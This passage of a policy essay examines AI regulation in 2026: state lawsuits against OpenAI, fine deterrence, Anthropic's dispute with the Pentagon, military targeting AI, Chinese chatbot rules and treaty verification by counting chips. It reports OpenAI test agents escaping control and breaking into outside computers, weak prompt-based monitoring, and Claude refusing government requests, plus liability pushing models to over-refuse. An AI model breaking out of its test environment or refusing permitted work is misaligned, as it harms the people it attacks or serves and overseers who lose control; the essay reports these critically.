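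An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or with the Constitution, perhaps because it burdens trade between states or forces companies to speak. The first argument is hard to make while there is no federal AI statute. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a comprehensive bill was still before Congress in November, even though OpenAI and Anthropic support it. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a spending bill.

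A second order, signed on 2 June 2026, set up the voluntary review of frontier models before release. A company may give the government exclusive access to a new model for up to 30 days, and the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models the scheme covers. The government didn't publish the framework for the review. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to release it, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the free-market Americans for Prosperity.

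In their letter, they accept that some details may need to stay secret and make the modest request to see the standards and procedures. Without these, companies can't prepare to meet the standards, and voters can't tell whether officials delayed a model because it was dangerous or because its maker had annoyed the White House.

On 3 December, the Justice Department issued a memo on how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to bring charges under existing law. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department will not be a "general regulator" of AI and that the memo creates no new legal duties. Prosecutors will ask what the company's AI may do, how the company tracks risks and how managers respond to incidents. A company can get credit for a serious programme even if it failed to prevent a crime. In the department's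 announcement, the official Stephen Weiss urged companies to "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing" (Department of Justice, 2026).

Under the memo, instructing an AI system to obey the law is not enough to show that a programme works. But evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on prompts, or on other AI systems, to control models during tests (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

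But the memo says that unplanned behaviour by an AI system is not in itself a crime. Prosecutors would look for executives who took part willfully or were willfully blind, which in American law roughly means suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding proof of it. The OpenAI executives who dismissed a warning about poor monitoring might not meet that test. They could say they knew the monitoring was imperfect but had no idea the agents would attack anyone.

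The Justice Department now has one team to challenge state AI laws and another to coordinate cases about the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). These jobs are compatible, but together they leave a gap. A company that tests a dangerous model carelessly may have committed no federal crime, and the federal government is trying to weaken the state laws that might apply.

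### Suing without an AI law

A court can hold an AI company responsible without an AI statute. If a badly maintained lorry loses a wheel and injures a cyclist, the cyclist can sue under general rules about carelessness, and lawyers are now applying such rules to AI.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company had a duty to take care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused the harm | Compensation |
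| Product liability | The product had a defective design or inadequate warnings, and this caused an injury | Compensation, in some cases even if the company was careful |
| Consumer protection | The company acted deceptively or unfairly; a state usually needn't show that a particular customer lost money | A penalty for each violation, refunds, an order to stop |
| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interfered with a right that the whole public shares | An order to end the danger or pay for removing it |

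California used the last two claims against OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026 and demanded documents in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while knowingly running dangerous ones in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

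To win on deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's assurances were likely to mislead people. OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed should help. The nuisance claim looks harder because the agents broke into particular computers, and the state has to persuade the court that careless testing endangers the public as a whole. Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. Three paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to end a California nuisance case over lead paint in homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids.

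OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This may be true, but it isn't a complete defence. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for losing the barges they were towing in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Although few tugs carried radios then, the court decided that a whole industry could be careless.

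The suit may be useful even if the state loses, because a judge can make OpenAI hand over internal emails and make its executives answer questions under oath. The complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and heavily edited letters. If the state wins, the judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests properly and could appoint an expert to check. A court would then be supervising an AI laboratory without any legislature having decided how that should work.

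Other states have focused on ChatGPT's users. Florida sued OpenAI in June on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and deceptive practices, and the suit carries penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state wants a court order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

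Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Montana had passed its Right to Compute Act only the year before, so a state can distrust limits on computing and still want to punish a company for misleading parents. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. The states say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. Iowa added a count about the testing of autonomous agents.

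These suits give voluntary promises some legal force. The states use OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research as evidence that its concern for safety was a façade. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that any they make match what they tell regulators. A company that takes this advice may keep its promises more reliably, or it may make fewer.

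Private plaintiffs have a harder task, because they usually have to prove that the chatbot caused their injury. Suppose a man with a long history of depression talks to a chatbot for months and then kills himself. His family may have the whole conversation and still struggle to show that he would have lived if he had never used the chatbot. They may also have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product and that its words aren't protected speech. In a 2025 case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech.

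Liability can also make guardrails stricter than they should be. A family can sue over an answer that contributed to a death, but a nurse can hardly sue over a refusal that wasted ten minutes, so a company that wants to avoid lawsuits will refuse too much. Courts could reduce this pressure by considering whether the company took reasonable care, including care not to block useful answers, and not only whether serious harm occurred.

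### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught is more than the company gains by breaking the rule.

Suppose a company with a yearly turnover of $50 billion can release a model a month early by skipping a legally required safety test. The extra month is worth $400 million in profit, and the company has a 50% chance of getting caught. A fine of $1 million, the most that California can impose for one violation, has an expected cost of $0.5 million, or 0.125% of the gain. Even if the company were certain to get caught, it would make $399 million by breaking the law.

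The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion, with an expected cost of $750 million. The company would lose $350 million on average by releasing early, so it should wait unless it thinks its chance of getting caught is below about 27%.

This comparison makes the EU's penalties look stronger than they are, because regulators rarely impose the maximum. European data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023, a record at the time, was roughly 1%. If the Commission also imposed only a quarter of its maximum, the expected cost in the example would fall to about $190 million, and releasing early would be profitable again.

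Penalties from state lawsuits could exceed those under California's AI law. At Florida's $10,000 per violation, a court would need to count 150,000 violations to match the EU's $1.5 billion. ChatGPT probably has more users than that in Florida, but a judge might instead count each advertisement as a violation, which would make the total far smaller.

The power to withdraw a model may deter companies more than any of these fines. If the AI Office took the model off the market for three months, and Europe brought in a third of the profit, the company would lose the $400 million it gained by hurrying. The Office could also act while the danger still existed, whereas a fine may come years later.

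Real companies aren't quite this calculating. Executives also care about their reputations, and many engineers don't want to hurt anyone. The embarrassment of a $1 million fine could hurt a company far more than losing the money. But companies with honest, careful executives need a deterrent least, so legislators should set fines that would deter the others.

### Australia without mandatory guardrails

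In September 2024, Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Companies would have had to manage risks, test their systems, keep people in control and let those affected challenge decisions. In August 2025, the government's economic advisers, the Productivity Commission, recommended pausing the guardrails and using existing laws first. That December, the government's National AI Plan left the guardrails out and relied on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI safety institute to advise the regulators.

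Six months later, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government didn't find out until September. Information Age reported in November 2026 that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning a crackdown. California's complaint also cites attacks by OpenAI's agents on foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

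The guardrails might have done little to stop the breach, so it doesn't show that dropping them was a mistake. They were meant mostly for organisations that supply or use AI in Australia, and the agent broke in from an American company's computers. Existing law didn't fit well either, because hacking offences generally require a person who intended to get in without permission, and OpenAI's staff apparently had no such intention.

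The delay in telling the government is the clearest failure. A short law could require any company whose AI system enters someone else's computers to tell the owner within, say, 72 hours of finding out. This would put little burden on honest companies and wouldn't restrict what anybody does with a chatbot. New York's 72-hour deadline is a reasonable model, but its definition of an incident is too narrow, because it would probably exclude a breach that injured nobody.

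### Slow, captured and inconsistent

Critics of AI laws often say that legislatures are too slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the act won't fully apply until 2028. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it applied. A company can release several generations of models in that time.

This is a good objection to laws that describe a particular technology, but it is weaker against laws that give an authority lasting powers, such as the power to inspect a model, because those powers also apply to models nobody had imagined when the law passed. Governments can also act quickly under old laws. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack, using general laws on nuisance and unfair competition, though the judgment may take years.

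Another objection is that the industry will capture its regulators, so that officials serve the companies they are supposed to supervise. New York's law lost its ban and most of its fines after technology companies lobbied against it. In November 2025, while Hochul was still deciding whether to sign the bill, a political network whose backers included OpenAI's Greg Brockman announced plans to oppose one of the bill's sponsors, Alex Bores, in a future election. Capture can also be less visible. The letter to Trump warns that sharing the federal framework with only the largest companies could entrench them, since a small laboratory can't meet standards it has never seen.

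Publishing the rules would help, and so would paying regulators enough to keep experts from leaving for the companies. Charges on the largest developers will fund New York's new office. This protects the office from budget cuts but makes it depend on the companies it oversees, so the legislature should set the charges in law rather than let the office negotiate them.

Having many enforcers also makes regulatory capture harder. A company with allies in the federal government still has to deal with ten state attorneys general, some Republican and some Democratic. This is an advantage of the patchwork that the Trump administration complains about.

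The administration is right that 50 different sets of rules could hurt start-ups. A firm of five people that sells hiring software might need separate legal advice for Colorado, Texas and New York City, while a large company already employs lawyers in all three. But the complaint hardly applies to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The two laws use the same thresholds, and their heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue. Where they differ, as on the deadline for reporting incidents, a company can usually follow the stricter rule in both states.

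Congress could keep most of the benefits of both federal and state regulation by setting one national standard and letting the states enforce it. It did this for children's online privacy in 1998, when it allowed state attorneys general to sue companies that broke the federal rule. A start-up would have one set of rules to follow, and a large company could not avoid enforcement by winning over one federal agency.

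## Limits on governments, and agreements between them

Governments that enforce AI guardrails also use AI. Police can use it to search camera footage, armies to pick targets, and immigration agencies to decide whom to investigate. A government may be less strict with itself than with companies, so someone else has to be able to restrain it.

### What the laws leave out

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company supplies them. If the police later use an army's image-recognition software, the Act covers it, but the Act also makes exceptions for the police. It bans them from using live facial recognition in public places except to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks and locate suspects in serious crimes. They also register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU's database that the public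 can't see.

California's and New York's laws on frontier models regulate developers and don't limit what a government may do with a model it buys. White House guidance sets rules for federal agencies' own AI, but it leaves out national security systems.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because an agency that published its methods for catching spies would help spies avoid them. But a government can keep a method secret from the public and still let inspectors see it. In Britain, a minister and a judge must both approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants, and the judge's office also inspects the intelligence agencies. Inspectors with security clearance could similarly test an agency's AI.

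Even where disclosure rules apply, agencies may ignore them. Federal agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, but Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, report that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have failed to meet even the minimal standards the Trump administration set. People can't challenge a system they have never heard of. Nobody fines a federal department for an incomplete list, although California can fine an AI company that breaks its own published safety framework.

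### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also try to limit a government, through the terms on which it sells its product. Anthropic tried this with the US military, and most of what happened is undisputed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) sets out the facts. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

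American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a military agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks a target without a human decision.

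That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law didn't anticipate what AI can do with Americans' data. The Pentagon held that the military, not a supplier, decides which lawful operations to carry out.

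On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. The two justifications seem to contradict each other.

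Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military work. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, the official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company. A month later, the D.C. Circuit ruled against it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

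| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A law from 2010 on sabotage by "an adversary" | A law from 2018 on sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Was Anthropic a risk? | No more than any other AI supplier | The Pentagon had ample grounds to think so |
| Why did officials act? | To punish the company for criticising them | Because it refused a contract term they considered essential |
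| Result | Strikes down the designation under this law, Trump's ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain |

The wording of the two laws probably explains part of the difference, since the term "any person" fits an American company more easily than "an adversary" does. The courts also read the facts differently. The D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had more than once blocked government users' requests. Lin found that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or shut down a model it had delivered. The government repeatedly cited a case in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to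 fix the problem.

The appeals court majority in Washington took seriously the danger that an overly restricted model could stop working and ruin a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That danger is real with any model trained to refuse. But the email about a nearly finished contract makes it hard to believe officials feared sabotage. The blacklisting looks more like a hard bargaining tactic, and a powerful one because it threatened billions of dollars in revenue.

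For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but it can't stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small sample for a prediction.

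### Whether a company should have a veto

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold "veto power" over it. There is a democratic argument for his position, since Americans can vote out a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company with good limits today could adopt worse ones under its next chief executive. It might, for example, refuse to help defend an ally because it sells a lot of software to the attacker.

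*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the case more moderately. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that the military depends on reserving control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the product will do.

"Veto" can mean two different things. A company may refuse to sell its product for certain uses and say so before anyone signs a contract, as drug companies do when they refuse to supply drugs for executions. The customer can then look elsewhere. Or a company may insist on approving operations as they happen. The Pentagon alleged that Anthropic had wanted something like this, with officers phoning the company for permission to make an exception to its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operational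 decisions beyond its usage policy. If it had, the Pentagon would have been right to refuse, because nobody should have to wait for a software company's permission during a battle.

The Pentagon was also free to refuse the published limits and buy from someone else, as Lin agreed. But it shouldn't be able to ruin a company for saying no. Anthropic argues in its petition that the September ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. This seems to me the best reason for the full court to take the case, because companies will hardly ever refuse if it costs them billions of dollars.

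A company's refusal does little to protect the public if its rivals agree. xAI quickly accepted a contract without restrictions. OpenAI announced limits much like Anthropic's, but according to an opinion article in Lawfare, its published contract limits autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. Hegseth can rewrite that policy. The surveillance clause prohibits only "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, so it would allow monitoring with a few constraints.

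Americans' protection from AI surveillance shouldn't depend on which company wins a contract. Congress could require a warrant before an agency uses AI to combine an American's records, and could require a person to approve each lethal strike. A contract allowing "all lawful uses" would then be subject to those limits, whichever company supplied the model. Until Congress acts, even weak company terms are better than none, because they may be the only limit.

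### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. American forces used Maven, a Palantir system that analyses intelligence with AI and reportedly ran Claude at the time, to help choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

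One of the strikes on the first day destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of the dead were children. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that the US military has not officially acknowledged responsibility.

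AI's role is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review, which found flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline names only AI, although the review found several causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

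If a human did decide, it also matters how much time that person had. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to check a target against recent images. Checking 1,000 targets in a day would then take 125 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, so analysts may have had more time than this suggests, but staffing cuts would have reduced it.

Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare would not have prevented a strike that a person approved. As with automated welfare decisions, human approval adds little if the person only signs off on the software's answer. The military could require a recent image of every target and a review by a second analyst who hasn't seen Maven's recommendation.

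US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This could help, since software might notice a playground that a tired analyst misses, but not if the software checks targets against the same outdated database. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early military AI in Somalia reduced harm to civilians. Civilian harm rose when the US introduced AI there, although that alone doesn't prove AI was the cause.

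### Guardrails that censor

A government can also use guardrails to control what people say. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft measures on "human-like" AI services, meaning chatbots that imitate a personality and form an emotional bond with the user.

Much of the draft would protect people. Companies would have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and remind them to take a break after two hours. The draft would bar companies from designing a chatbot to replace human company or make users dependent on it. If someone threatened suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation. Children would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship. These are serious attempts to deal with real harms, and American families have sued chatbot companies for lacking some of these protections.

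The draft would also forbid chatbots from producing content that endangers national security, damages the nation's honour and interests, or spreads rumours that disturb economic or social order. China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, already require such services to uphold "core socialist values". A company that fears losing its licence will interpret these phrases broadly. Its chatbot might then refuse to talk with a lonely user about a brother whom the police arrested at a protest.

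The protective rules can make the political ones easier to enforce. The company has to monitor intimate conversations to notice that a user is becoming dependent or suicidal, and the same monitoring can detect dissent. This is a risk in any country, but it is greater where the government controls the courts and the press, because a user has nobody independent to complain to.

Governments can protect users without censorship, however. California's law on companion chatbots also requires companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI, have a plan for suicidal users and remind children to take breaks, but it doesn't forbid any political opinions. Legislators elsewhere could copy China's two-hour reminder without the clause about national honour.

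### What states have agreed

No country can make another country's laboratories follow its guardrails, so governments have begun to negotiate. Most of the results bind nobody.

| Agreement or forum | What binds whom | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Binds states that ratify it, once enough have done so | National defence excluded |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Binds nobody; the panel reports and the governments talk | Excluded |
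| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Binds nobody; voluntary declaration | Not the subject |
| Summit on military AI in Spain, February 2026 | Binds nobody; declaration by some participants | The subject |
| US-China talks | Bind nobody | A 2024 statement covers nuclear weapons |

The Council of Europe's AI convention has the most legal force. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, and countries outside Europe can also join the convention. States that ratify it must ensure that their public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that people can challenge harmful decisions. They have more choice about how to deal with private companies. They don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, though other human rights law still covers those. The convention takes effect only after five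 ratifications, including at least three by Council members. The United States signed in 2024 but won't be bound by the convention's duties unless it ratifies.

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence every year without telling governments what to do. The United States voted against their appointment. A shared account of the evidence is still useful, because countries that disagree about whether a danger exists are unlikely to agree on a limit.

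The two summits show that countries agree less as the subject gets more sensitive. The United States and China both endorsed the broad declaration in New Delhi. In Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration on military AI, and neither the United States nor China did.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one important limit, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This resembles one of the examples in the Red Lines call, but it is a statement by two leaders, with no inspections. Trump's remarks about discussing guardrails with Xi in May 2026 revealed very little about what either side might accept.

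### Checking a treaty by counting chips

Even if the United States and China agreed that nobody may train a model above some size without first showing that it is safe, each would suspect the other of cheating. Inspectors can see the equipment needed to train a model, though they can't see the model's abilities from outside a building.

A high-end AI chip sold in 2023 does roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take 30,000 chips about 96 days. The chips would use around 40 megawatts of electricity, as much as a town. Such a site is hard to hide from satellites, and only a few factories make the most advanced chips.

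Verification could start with a register in which chip makers report every advanced chip they sell and owners report where each one is. A chip could confirm its rough location by answering a coded signal from a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away.

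The inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips regularly store a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The chips' owner would keep records of the training, and inspectors would repeat selected parts of it and compare the fingerprints. A fingerprint doesn't reveal the model, which should reduce companies' fear of espionage.

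Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company secretly used 10% of its chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of those chips about 96% of the time. If it used only 1%, the inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for similar odds.

This works only for chips on the register. A government could smuggle chips, make its own in secret or spread training across many small sites. Inspectors could miss this, as international inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. But those inspectors then got stronger powers, and an imperfect system can still make cheating slow, expensive and risky. A harder problem is that developers can improve a finished model with further training that uses much less computing power, so a treaty that covered only huge training runs would miss some dangerous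 progress.

### Whether enforcement would be worse than the danger

Some people fear a global enforcer more than they fear AI. Much of their argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), although he used it to explain why such enforcement might be necessary. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, humanity hasn't drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from simple materials, he argues, a few people among billions would have used one.

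If AI made mass killing that easy, deterrence would fail against people who don't mind dying, and one country with weak policing could endanger all the others. Bostrom concludes that the world might then need extremely effective policing and global governance. He imagines everyone wearing an ironically named "freedom tag", a collar of cameras and microphones that AI monitors all day. He recognises that such a system could help a tyrant. A world government with those collars could crush any opposition, and its victims would have no other country to flee to.

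The objection is very strong against the collars, but a treaty on frontier training would be much less intrusive. It could cover only training runs above a high threshold, which would leave a person with a laptop as free as before. Inspectors could be limited to a few hundred large data centres, with no access to homes and no authority over what people say to a chatbot.

The treaty could also divide the power to enforce it, so that no single country could abuse that power. One body would keep the register, another would inspect, and the member states would vote on penalties, such as cutting off a country's supply of chips. None of them would need an army. But divided bodies can block one another, and a powerful country may be able to stop enforcement. In 2017, Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to end an investigation into who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

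Narrow powers can also grow. A government that has data-centre inspectors may later want them to look for pirated films or banned political groups. The treaty could forbid inspectors to read users' data and let companies challenge a search in court, but these rules won't work unless rival countries are all watching the inspectors.

The biggest difficulty is that training a model to a given level of performance takes less and less computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the amount needed had halved about every eight months. If that continued for five years, the training run that now needs 30,000 chips would need about 170. Inspectors would then have to search ordinary offices, and Bostrom's argument for watching everyone would become much harder to resist.

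Inspecting only large facilities therefore gives governments time to repair software, stockpile vaccines and make dangerous materials harder to obtain. Governments shouldn't be able to widen the inspectors' powers quietly as the threshold becomes obsolete. A treaty could lapse every five years unless national parliaments renewed it, although a country that wanted to cheat might wait for it to lapse.
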